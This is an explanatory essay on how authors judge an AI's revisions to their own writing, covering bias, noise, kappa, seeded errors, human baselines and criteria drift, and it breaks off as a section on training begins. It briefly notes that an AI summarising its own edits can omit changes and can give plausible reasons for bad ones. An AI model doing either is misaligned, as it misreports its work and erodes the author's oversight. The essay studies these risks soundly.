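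People who edit an AI's text themselves may notice less of what remains of it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people writing pieces where personal style matters, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each person wrote some pieces alone. For the others, they listed the details they wanted, an AI turned these into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

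The measuring tool was again a model that turns text into numbers, but this one was trained to give similar numbers to texts by the same author. By this measure, editing moved the drafts towards the person's own unaided writing and away from the AI's. But the edited drafts were still a good deal closer to AI text than to the person's unaided writing. They were also closer to other people's edited drafts than to what the same person had written alone.

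The participants, however, thought that editing had improved the drafts, and on average they rated the edited drafts as almost exactly as representative of their style as the pieces they had written alone.

Baumler and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have overlooked the remaining traces because they were looking for well-known ones, like dashes and the word "delve". Or the tool may pick up patterns that people don't count as part of their style, in which case they overlooked nothing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The tool also compared an edited wedding vow with samples of the participants' unaided writing on other tasks, so some of the distance it measured could come from the difference between, say, a vow and an apology.

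All of these texts began as AI drafts, so nobody had an original of their own to compare them with. An author-judge does, which should make the AI's habits easier to see. Experience may also help. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) had academics edit abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Their edits hint that experienced academic writers are better at spotting the quirks of AI text, while familiarity with AI tools made little difference. But the academics were not editing their own abstracts either.

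The result would carry over most directly to an author who has already accepted a lot of revisions. By the fifth round, the text on the screen is partly the AI's, and the author may be comparing the next revision with that version instead of with what they first wrote. (Whether authors prefer their own wording, once they can tell it apart, is a separate question.)

### What tracked changes show

Many of these problems can be remedied by having the software mark every change. A tracked-changes view compares the old file with the new one and shows each insertion and deletion. The swap of "consider" for "offer" and the wrong dose in the tidied table both appear in red. The author no longer has to find the changes from memory, which was the task studied in the proofreading experiments.

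This only works if the program compares the two files itself. If the AI summarizes its own changes, the summary can leave things out, and AlShikh's results suggest it sometimes would. The comparison also has to cover everything the author cares about, since a view that tracks wording may not show a broken formula or a lost cross-reference.

Even a complete comparison shows small changes much more clearly than large ones. Suppose the AI rewrites a paragraph of six sentences as four. The program will probably strike out the whole old paragraph and insert the new one. If the old version had an exception for pregnant patients and the new one doesn't, the exception appears in the struck-out text, but nothing distinguishes it from the five sentences that the AI only reworded. The specialist has to read both paragraphs to find what is missing. Splitting and merging, which are hard for models, also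 produce comparisons in which nearly everything is marked as changed.

The view also doesn't mark what the AI should have changed but didn't. Suppose a revision shortens the interval for the urine test from two weeks to one, and the specialist accepts it, but the summary table on the last page still lists two weeks. The guideline now gives two different intervals, and the table has no mark because nobody changed it. An author who goes from mark to mark, as the software makes it easy to do, will never look at that page.

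An author can also miss a shift made up of changes too small to object to one at a time. Suppose a guideline contains 30 cautious phrases, such as "probably" and "in some patients", and over an afternoon the AI proposes cutting 20 of them, each time to shorten a sentence. Each cut may be reasonable, and the specialist could read every one carefully and accept them all, but the guideline would then sound far more certain than the evidence allows. The tracked-changes view shows 20 separate decisions about wording and not the total. Abdulhai and colleagues found their shift in adjectives and pronouns by counting words across whole essays, and the specialist would need a similar count to see that two-thirds of the cautious phrases had gone.

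## Does an author favour their own version or the AI's?

Even if the kidney specialist notices every change and understands what each one does, they still have to choose between the two versions. Research on how people treat advice and value things they have made predicts that they will lean towards their own version, but research on fluent machine-written text and computer aids predicts that they will favour the AI's. Hardly any of this research, on either side, involved authors judging revisions to their own work.

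### Taking advice

In the usual experiment on advice, a person estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists measure how far the person moved:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. If the specialist first plans to repeat a test after 14 days, the AI proposes 7, and the specialist settles on 12, the weight is 2/7, or about 0.29.

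In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found that people give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, and called this egocentric discounting. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) had 30 students estimate the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. Each student then saw estimates by other students and could revise their own, with a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the students on average, so giving the advice a weight of about one half would have been sensible. The students gave it an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than one half. A later analysis of 129 datasets on advice found an average weight of 0.39.

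Yaniv's explanation is that people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. In line with this, the more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest. An author judging revisions to their own work has more reasons to recall than anyone else.

Unlike the students, an author who can only accept or reject a revision cannot compromise. A specialist who would have settled on 12 days has to choose between their own 14 and the AI's 7, and 14 is closer. A moderate preference for one's own estimate can therefore become a flat rejection. In Yaniv's experiment, the students gave the advice a weight of about 0.3 or less in 58% of their final answers, and about 0.7 or more in only 22%. If they had been forced to pick the nearer estimate, they would usually have kept their own.

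The size of the proposed change matters too. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the more knowledgeable half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and only 0.17 to distant advice. The less knowledgeable half showed no such decline. If authors behave like the knowledgeable half, they will be more open to small revisions than to large ones, even when the large ones are right.

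People may also hold other people's reasoning to a higher standard than their own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked people to solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then to assess explanations presented as other people's, one of which was secretly their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half the participants did notice, and that they tended to be the ones who had done well on the problems. Some of the others may just not have been paying attention. Still, the design bears on whether an author's original sentence would survive the scrutiny that the author gives the AI's.

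### When the adviser is a machine

It is unclear whether people discount a machine's advice more than a person's. Yaniv describes an earlier forecasting experiment in which people gave their own forecast about twice the weight of a statistical one. The statistical forecast therefore got about one third of the weight, much the same as a human adviser's advice gets. In some other experiments, people preferred human advice even when the algorithm was better, while in others they preferred the algorithm.

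A language model also differs from the advisers in these experiments because it can give a reason for every revision, while they gave only a number. If Yaniv is right that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, authors should discount explained revisions less. That would help when the reasons are good, but a model can also write a plausible reason for a bad change.

Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A specialist who catches the AI getting a dose wrong in chapter one might therefore judge its revisions to chapter two too harshly.

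### Overvaluing one's own work

People also tend to overvalue what they have made. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2011), in *The IKEA effect*, gave each of 52 students a plain storage box, either as a kit to assemble or already assembled. Those who built the box offered an average of $0.78 for it, and the others offered $0.48. In another experiment, people folded paper frogs and cranes and offered $0.23 for their own, while other people offered $0.05 for the same ones. Expertly folded ones drew offers of $0.27. A small follow-up suggested that people who had folded the paper expected others to value their work as highly as they themselves did.

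The effect depended on the work being finished. People who built a Lego set offered about twice as much for it as for their partner's, but the difference was no longer significant if they had taken the set apart again. So an author may be less protective of a rough draft than of a chapter they consider finished.

Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, pooled 45 studies and found that making something raised its value to the maker by 0.57 standard deviations on average. Correcting for weak results that probably went unpublished reduced this to 0.38. The effect was larger when people felt a stronger sense of ownership. Mochon, Norton and Ariely, in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, link it to feelings of competence. A specialist whose reputation rests on a guideline has strong feelings of both ownership and competence.

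The evidence is less clear for text. Pelled ran three experiments in which some people put the scrambled pieces of a health message in order and others only read it. In the two student samples, people who assembled the message put a higher price on the editing work but did not rate the text higher. In the third, larger sample, they rated it slightly higher. But they were arranging somebody else's arguments, which is very different from writing a guideline.

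*MyPortfolio* (Brunner, Gamm and Mill, 2022) offers a good counterexample. Participants built one investment portfolio by following instructions, then valued both it and another they had not built. They felt more attached to their own, but the average difference in value was only 0.14%. This may be because a portfolio's value depends on what it pays, while a paper frog's value depends on how someone feels about it. If so, a specialist might be fond of a dosing table and still judge corrections to it fairly, but be less fair about the prose around it.

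### Why an author might defer to the AI

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* is the main evidence for the opposite tendency. The researchers took 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. They asked 297 people with a background in the field to edit either the original abstracts or the AI's until they were fit to submit. Each person edited three abstracts and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result.

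When the editors did not know where the abstracts came from, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI's abstracts than in the human ones, even though the human ones had already appeared at leading conferences. They were also more confident in their edits to the AI's abstracts. Much of that extra confidence seems to come from how smoothly the text read. On average, editors rated the AI's abstracts 73 out of 100 for readability and the human ones 68. Once the researchers accounted for these ratings, the difference in confidence fell by nearly half and was no longer statistically significant.

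Editors with doctorates, by contrast, made more changes to the AI's abstracts than to the human ones. The researchers suggest that less experienced writers mistook fluency for quality. But 80% of the editors were students, so the result for those with doctorates probably rests on a fairly small group.

People may edit a text less because it needs less work, not because they are deferring to it. Reviewers accepted 71% of the edited AI abstracts and 73% of the edited human ones, a difference that could easily be chance, so the lighter editing did no obvious harm. More importantly, the experiment only shows how people treat an AI's text when they have no version of their own to defend.

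Experts can also be swayed in their own field. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled were worse at spotting difficult cancers with the aid. In another study, researchers altered the asking prices on property listings, and estate agents' valuations followed those prices as closely as students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most agents denied it.

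An author judging an AI's revisions could make the estate agents' mistake in either direction. If people stay close to the first version they see, the author will favour the original at first, but may come to favour the AI's text after accepting several rounds of revisions.

Requarth also argues that someone can reject every suggestion an AI makes and still end up thinking about different questions. If the AI comments mostly on the guideline's wording, the specialist may spend the afternoon on that and never reconsider the evidence. The acceptance rate would not reveal this. Requarth knows of no study that has looked for such shifts by tracking scientists who use AI in their own field.

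### Showing the same fix to the writer and a stranger

An author who rejects most of an AI's revisions may be defensive, or the revisions may be bad. The cleanest test is to show fixes already known to be good to both writers and judges who are new to the text. If the writers reject them more often, something about having written the text is responsible.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, ran this test on language models. They used prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or including a particular word. The test had four steps:

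1. A model wrote a draft that broke at least one requirement.
2. The program confirmed that a small edit would fix the problem without breaking any other checkable requirement.
3. The model that wrote the draft accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation.
4. A model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation, without being told who wrote the draft.

| Model that wrote the drafts | Drafts | Writer rejected the fix | Fresh judge rejected the fix |
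|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Writers and fresh judges did not clearly differ in how often they rejected good fixes. Overall, writers rejected them 5.1 percentage points less often, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.9 points less to 2.7 points more.

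The table also shows a weakness in the design. The writers' rejection rates are all close to 15%, while the fresh judges' rates range from 9% to 44%. Llama's drafts seem to have gone to strict judges and GPT-4o mini's to lenient ones. A strict comparison group could mask a real tendency to defend one's own draft.

Guey and Bougault also looked at the reasons models gave for rejecting fixes to their own writing. The stated reason was a flaw in the fix in 38 of 39 cases, and a preference for the original in only one. One objection was that an edit added the required name but spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. If that was true, the program had approved a bad edit and the model was right to reject it. But a stated reason can also be an excuse, as the estate agents' explanations were.

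The models were small and have since been overtaken. But even a perfect version of the test would be weak evidence about people, because a model has not spent a long time on its draft and does not risk its colleagues' respect by needing a correction. The fixes were also tiny and had a right answer, so they left less room for taste than most edits to prose do. And because every fix in the comparison was good by the program's standard, the test could detect false rejections but not false acceptances.

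### A version for people

A test on people could remove the problem of strict and lenient judges by having pairs of specialists swap texts. Each would judge fixes to their own text and to their partner's. Suppose that a specialist's chance of rejecting a fix is the sum of their own strictness (*s*), how unappealing the fixes to that text are (*d*), and an extra amount *A* if they wrote the text. Then the two specialists' rejection rates add up to:

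- own texts: (*s*₁ + *d*₁ + *A*) + (*s*₂ + *d*₂ + *A*)
- partner's texts: (*s*₁ + *d*₂) + (*s*₂ + *d*₁)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels out strictness and the quality of the fixes, leaving 2*A*, which depends only on the effect of having written the text.

The test should include harmful changes as well as good ones. A defensive author would reject more of both, while an author who knows the material better would reject more of the harmful ones and accept more of the good ones. The organisers would also have to establish which changes are good without relying on the author's opinion. Otherwise they might count the specialist's refusal to shorten the two-week interval as defensiveness, when it was based on knowledge of the rural clinics. They could use only changes they can check against outside facts, such as a dose that contradicts the drug's official label.

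Detecting a difference between rejection rates of 15% and 20% would take roughly 900 verdicts on good fixes to people's own texts and 900 on good fixes to other people's texts. If each specialist judged 20 of each, the study would need 45 specialists, and probably more, because one person's verdicts tend to resemble each other.

### Which way an author is likely to lean

Until someone runs that test, any prediction has to rely on the studies of boxes, dates and abstracts. Authors seem most likely to defend a passage that they worked hard on, consider finished and see as reflecting their competence, especially against a large change. The specialist rewrote the introduction six times, so they may well reject a new structure proposed by the AI even if it is an improvement.

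Specialists are more likely to defer when they have little invested in the passage and the edit is small and reads well. Expertise probably makes deference less likely, since the more knowledgeable students and the editors with doctorates resisted more, but the mammogram readers are a reason not to rely on that.

None of these experiments tested the effect of time pressure on authors. Yaniv's explanation suggests that an author in a hurry has less time to recall why they wrote a sentence as they did, and so has less reason to resist changing it, but this is my guess and a poor basis for policy. A large rewrite might still fail, because rejecting it is quicker than reading it, but a small edit is easy to accept. If the specialist copied a table from the last edition and is checking it at the end of the day, they are likely to accept the swap of "consider" for "offer" even though the evidence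 doesn't support it.

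## How can one judge's reliability be measured?

Knowing authors' usual biases doesn't tell us how far to trust one particular kidney specialist. If the specialist rejects a good revision, they might reject it every time, or they might have accepted it on another day. A check that finds one of these faults can miss the other.

### Bias and noise

Imagine that the specialist gives each revision a score for how much it improves the guideline, and accepts any revision that scores above zero. The score has three parts:

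score = *q* − *b* + *e*

The true improvement is *q*, which is negative for a harmful revision. The stable bias, *b*, is the number of points by which the specialist favours their own version, and is negative if they favour the AI's. The noise, *e*, varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because the specialist is tired or annoyed. It averages zero, and its standard deviation, *s*, measures its typical size.

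The average squared error of the scores is then *b*² + *s*². *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) takes this equation from the book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, and applies it to cancer doctors who outline tumours for radiotherapy. In a hospital with many doctors, one who always draws larger outlines than the others adds to the hospital's noise, because a patient's treatment depends on which doctor they get, but the same habit is a bias when one person judges everything.

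Bias and noise affect the verdicts differently. The table shows how often each of three judges would accept a revision that improves the guideline by 1.5 points and one that worsens it by 0.5 points, if the noise follows a bell curve.

| Judge | Accepts the good revision | Accepts the harmful revision |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, *s* = 1 | 93% | 31% |
| Favours own text (*b* = 1), *s* = 1 | 69% | 7% |
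| No bias, *s* = 2 | 77% | 40% |

The second judge favours their own text, so they reject more revisions of every kind, both good and harmful. The third judge's decisions are noisier, so they reject more good revisions and accept more harmful ones. Advice to be more lenient could help the second judge but not the third, because it would not make their decisions less noisy.

A single number can't fully describe a real author's bias, which can differ from one passage to the next and can include outdated beliefs about the rural clinics. Any error that the specialist would make again next month counts as bias here.

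Kahneman points out in UNSW's *Daniel Kahneman on 'noise'* (2021) that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, only in a set of them. One of the book's examples is a fingerprint analyst who reaches different conclusions about the same print on different occasions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's three kinds of reliability, which each need a separate check: whether judges agree with themselves over time, with each other, and with a known standard.

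### Judging the same revision twice

The easiest check is to show the specialist some old revisions again, mixed in with new ones. Since the old revisions haven't changed, any change in a verdict comes from either noise or a shift in the specialist's standards.

In *Consistency is Key* (2023), researchers had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. The tasks included deciding whether a post was offensive and whether one sentence followed from another. People repeated their first answer 74.2% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed about, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary texts.

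Suppose a judge has a usual answer to each yes-or-no question and departs from it at random with probability *x*. Two verdicts on the same question then match with probability (1 − *x*)² + *x*². A match rate of 74% means that the judge departs from the usual answer about 15% of the time, or in roughly one verdict in seven.

Experts can be just as inconsistent on borderline cases. In one study, 49 American pathologists each read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. They repeated their diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, but only 53% of the time for atypia, which means cells that are abnormal but not cancerous.

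A project on medieval inventories from Marseille comes closer to the work of an author-judge. Pizzorno (2026), in *Correction as Annotation*, had a model analyse the grammar of the inventories and, working alone, corrected its output over nine rounds. Some phrases came up again weeks or months later, which gave 286 pairs of decisions to compare. Pizzorno's decisions matched in 99% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the type of decision. But the inventories are full of stock phrases, and Pizzorno notes that consistency is easiest with repeated phrases. A model had also supplied a first answer each time, so some of the agreement may come from Pizzorno leaving those answers unchanged.

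The gap between judgments matters because a judge who remembers the first verdict can repeat it. *Consistency is Key* describes an earlier experiment on translation in which consistency fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to two weeks to a month. An author knows the text unusually well, so a gap of a month or more is preferable. Any revision they accepted is now part of the text, so the test has to show each passage as it stood before the revision. Changing the layout may also help. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators saw pairs of texts again after a long delay with the order reversed, and their ratings moved by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average on a five-point scale.

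Researchers rarely check how well annotators agree with themselves. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported this.

Even a perfect result would not show whether the judge is biased, because a specialist who rejects every change to the guideline's structure will reject the same changes again in six weeks.

### Adding a second judge

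Finding a bias requires someone else to judge the same revisions. In this invented example, the specialist and a colleague each judge 100 revisions.

| | Colleague accepts | Colleague rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist accepts | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| Specialist rejects | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 80 revisions, which sounds good. But both of them accept most revisions, so they would often agree even if they decided at random. With these acceptance rates, they would both accept 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the revisions by chance and both reject 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75%, for a total of 67.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

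κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

High agreement can also go with a low kappa in practice. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), two reviewers labelled the same 32 recordings of AI agents doing software work. On one question, about gaps in how the agents had checked their work, the reviewers agreed on 28 recordings (87.5%), but kappa was only 0.30 because they would have agreed on about 82% by chance alone. An author who accepts nearly everything will likewise agree with any other lenient judge on most revisions, even if neither reads carefully.

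The disagreements are more informative than kappa. In the invented example, the colleague accepted 15 revisions that the specialist rejected, and the reverse happened 5 times. If the two were equally strict, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. So the specialist is probably stricter, but we can't tell from the table which of them is right. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator marked 66.7% of texts as stigmatising, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%. The new annotator may have been oversensitive, or the returning annotators may have stopped noticing some of the stigma.

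It also helps to compare how often judges agree with each other with how often they agree with themselves. The people in *Consistency is Key* agreed with each other 66.7% of the time, not far below the 74.2% of the time they agreed with themselves. Two pathologists agreed on atypia 43% of the time, compared with 53% for one pathologist reading twice. Much of what looks like a difference of opinion between two people may be inconsistency within each of them. If the specialist agrees with themselves 95% of the time and with the colleague only 70%, the two probably have different standards. If both figures are about 70%, the revisions may just be hard to judge.

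*Consistency is Key* proposed using the two figures to tell matters of opinion from ambiguous questions, but they are a rough guide. Two experts then labelled each item as a matter of opinion, ambiguous or straightforward, and their labels did not explain the pattern of agreement.

### Kappa with only one judge

Kappa can also be used to measure how well a judge's first and second verdicts agree. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels the expert had invented, such as "contact" or "exchange". The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels.

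The expert can't have misunderstood the labels, so inventing a standard evidently doesn't guarantee applying it consistently. Shvets doesn't treat the changes as mistakes, because a myth can support several readings. The same reasoning would apply to an author who can't decide between two good openings for a chapter, but not to one who approves a dose in March and rejects it in May. This evidence also comes from only one person reading unusually open-ended material.

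A clear rule can make judges much more consistent. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists judged on two days whether the same 15 tumour samples reached a 1% cut-off for the protein PD-L1. Each pathologist's two verdicts on a sample matched 95.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.87. The training and the short gap between the two days probably also helped.

### Seeded changes

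Two judges can still agree and both be wrong. A *seeded change* avoids this problem because the person who plants it knows in advance whether it is good or bad. A colleague might halve a dose, or change "consider" to "offer" where the evidence is weak, and mix these changes in with the AI's real revisions.

If the specialist catches 18 of 30 harmful seeds, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 75%. With 120 seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 51% to 68%. In the 200-revision example, Judge A rejected 60% of the harmful revisions and Judge B rejected 36%, but a test with 30 harmful seeds per judge would show a clear difference between them only about half the time.

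The test needs good seeds as well as harmful ones, because someone who rejects everything will catch every harmful seed. Good seeds give an estimate of how often the specialist wrongly rejects a revision, and harmful seeds give an estimate of how often they wrongly accept one. These estimates include errors from both bias and noise, even biases that the specialist shares with every colleague.

Planting errors in papers has shown that even willing experts miss many of them. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* three papers, each containing nine major planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper and 3.0 in the last, and training made little difference. None of the reviewers had written the papers, so they missed these errors even though they came to the text fresh.

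Planted errors can also make a judge look better than it is. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which AI agents make financial spreadsheets and an automated judge grades them, mostly on qualities such as clear labels. To check the judge on each of its 109 criteria, the task's writer planted one violation in the model answer that was unambiguous but not easy to spot. The judge graded each of these spreadsheets and a matching clean version three times.

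| | Planted violations and clean copies | Real spreadsheets by AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| Satisfied criteria wrongly marked as violated | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The second column comes from 12 real spreadsheets that human experts also graded. The judge missed violations about three times as often in those as in the planted set. A planted error has to be clear enough that everyone accepts it as an error, which tends to make it easier to find. If the specialist catches 60% of the planted errors, their catch rate for the AI's own bad revisions could well be lower. One way to make planted errors more realistic is to reuse AI mistakes that someone discovered later.

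Poeltl and colleagues also had the judge grade 90 spreadsheets three times. It gave the same verdict all three times on 90.0% of the criteria. The judge's accuracy on the real spreadsheets was 96.4%, and if each verdict were independently correct at that rate, all three would be expected to agree on 89.7% of the criteria. The closeness of the two percentages suggests that many of the judge's errors were random, since repeating the same errors would have made it more consistent. This is weak evidence, because the percentages come from different sets of spreadsheets and some criteria are surely harder than others.

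When the author is the judge, someone else must plant the seeds, and that person has to know the subject well enough to make a plausible mistake. They should tell the specialist that some revisions are seeds, but not which ones. They must also keep a list of the seeds and remove every accepted one from the guideline before anyone uses it to treat a patient.

### Human work as a baseline

Suppose the specialist accepts only a third of an AI's revisions. To tell whether that reflects badly on the AI, it would help to know what share of a good human editor's revisions the specialist would accept. A *human baseline* provides this comparison by having the judge assess human work that has already passed.

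The best example comes from a software study published in March 2026. Researchers recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, from three well-known open-source projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their software. The researchers did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

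The AI patches came from models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in such projects. Of the 296 patches, 265, from five models, had passed the benchmark's automated tests, and 31 had failed. The maintainers said whether they would accept each patch or ask for changes. In scoring the models, the researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected, and they used the 31 failed patches to check this assumption. Those patches covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one of them.

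The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. On average, they rated the human patches about 90% of the way to being ready, so they still saw value in the ones they rejected. Assuming that good code always gets accepted would therefore mean blaming the AI for rejections that human code would also have received.

The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by the 68% baseline. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower on average than their automated test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even with this allowance for strict maintainers, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

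Dividing by the baseline corrects for false rejections but not for false acceptances. For example, if maintainers accept 68% of good patches, 20% of bad ones, and 34% of a model's patches overall, then the share of the model's patches that is good, *g*, satisfies 0.68*g* + 0.20(1 − *g*) = 0.34. So *g* is about 29%, well below the adjusted score of 50%. Harmful seeds would show how large the correction for false acceptances should be.

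The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so a raw score of 34% could mean an adjusted score from 43% to 63%.

The maintainers worked in slightly artificial conditions. They reviewed old problems without the automated checks they would normally run, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. The AI models had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, couldn't respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how maintainers would judge patches from late-2026 models, though the method is still useful.

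Maintainers resemble author-judges in that they look after the material and know its history, though they may not have written the code in question. For the guideline, a tester could use a human editor's corrections that the specialist accepted for an earlier edition. If the specialist now accepts only 70% of those, a 60% acceptance rate for the AI looks much better than it did. An author is more likely than a maintainer to recognise an old correction, however, so edits that a respected colleague had accepted in a similar guideline might work better. (How to conceal who wrote each version is a separate problem.)

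### When the standard moves

All these checks are harder to interpret if the judge's standard changes during the work. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this *criteria drift*. They gave nine people who build products with language models a tool for grading a model's output, and watched them use it. In the task they provided, the model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

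The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. One said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants at first failed any output that included a word that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the words were proper nouns.

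Several participants went back to change earlier grades. One instead tried to stay consistent with them, and so twice failed an output that seemed acceptable. A repeat test would have scored that participant as consistent, although those grades no longer reflected the participant's opinion.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) reports drift among experts in nutrition and mathematics teaching, who wrote criteria before and after seeing a model's answers. After seeing the answers, experts, ordinary users and language models all wrote criteria about features of those answers. Such criteria can be useful when an answer contains an error nobody had thought of. But they could also lead the kidney specialist to judge the AI on what it wrote and overlook what it left out.

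Judges' scores sometimes drift because the judges are learning the task. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores had little in common. When two of them scored a set of the texts again, their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own first ones. They seem to have moved towards a shared understanding of the task, which would have looked like inconsistency in a repeat test. The researchers had picked many of the texts because the annotators had disagreed about them, so some of the convergence may have happened even without learning.

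To test for drift, the specialist can judge some of the first revisions again at the end. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) similarly had people label the same texts before and after the main round of work. The direction of the changes helps distinguish drift from noise. Suppose the specialist judges 40 early revisions again and changes 10 verdicts. If 5 go from accept to reject and 5 go the other way, that looks like noise. If 9 go from reject to accept, the specialist has probably become more lenient, since noise alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

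To check whether the specialist's new standard is better, the tester can plant revisions known to be good or harmful in the first and last batches. A specialist who is learning should catch more of the harmful revisions by the end and accept at least as many of the good ones. If they accept more of both, they have only become more lenient. Either way, the early and late verdicts follow different standards, so the specialist should review the early ones again before publishing.

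The maintainers in the software study showed no sign of becoming stricter or more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same problem. But they applied standards their projects had built up over years, and an author whose standard exists only in their head may be more likely to shift it.

### What more judges buy

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces noise, and the *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts by how much. It starts from the reliability of a single judge, *r*, which is the share of the variation in that judge's scores that would show up again in the scores of another comparable judge. The rest is noise. The reliability of the average of *k* judges is

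*r*ₖ = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The formula works because averaging the scores of *k* independent judges divides the noise variance by *k* and leaves the rest of the variance unchanged. When *r* = 0.5, noise makes up half of the variance in one judge's scores. Adding a second judge halves the noise variance and raises the reliability to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, a larger gain than any later judge adds. Three judges give 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75, and it takes nine to reach 0.9.

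But high reliability doesn't mean the judges are right. Poeltl and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the scores from their automated judge and those from a judge that used a stronger model. The stronger model scored the spreadsheets 1.9 points lower out of 100 on average, but a constant difference like that doesn't affect a correlation. If both judges are too lenient, their scores can still correlate perfectly. A shared bias towards fluent prose is worse, because it makes the judges favour the same revisions and so raises their measured reliability.

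Averaging does not remove a bias that the judges share. If *k* judges each have a bias of *b* and independent random errors with standard deviation *s*, the average squared error of their mean score is *b*² + *s*²/*k*. When *b* and *s* are both 1, the error is 2 with one judge, 1.5 with two and 1.33 with three, and it stays above 1 however many judges are added.

This is why a specialist gains less from judging everything twice than from asking someone who didn't write the guideline to judge the revisions too. In the same example, averaging two of the specialist's own scores from different days reduces the error from 2 to 1.5. Averaging the specialist's score with that of a colleague who is just as noisy but has no attachment to the text would halve the bias as well as the noise variance, reducing the error to 0.5² + 1/2 = 0.75. This calculation may overstate the benefit, because the colleague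 may have biases of their own and may not know about the lab delay at the rural clinics.

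## What happens when an AI is trained to please one judge?

A colleague's second opinion is even more useful if a developer plans to train an AI on the specialist's verdicts, because the AI can also learn the specialist's mistakes.

### From verdicts to training

The simplest way to use the kidney specialist's taste is to have the AI write ten drafts of a revision and let the specialist pick the best. Researchers call this *best-of-N*, and it leaves the AI unchanged.

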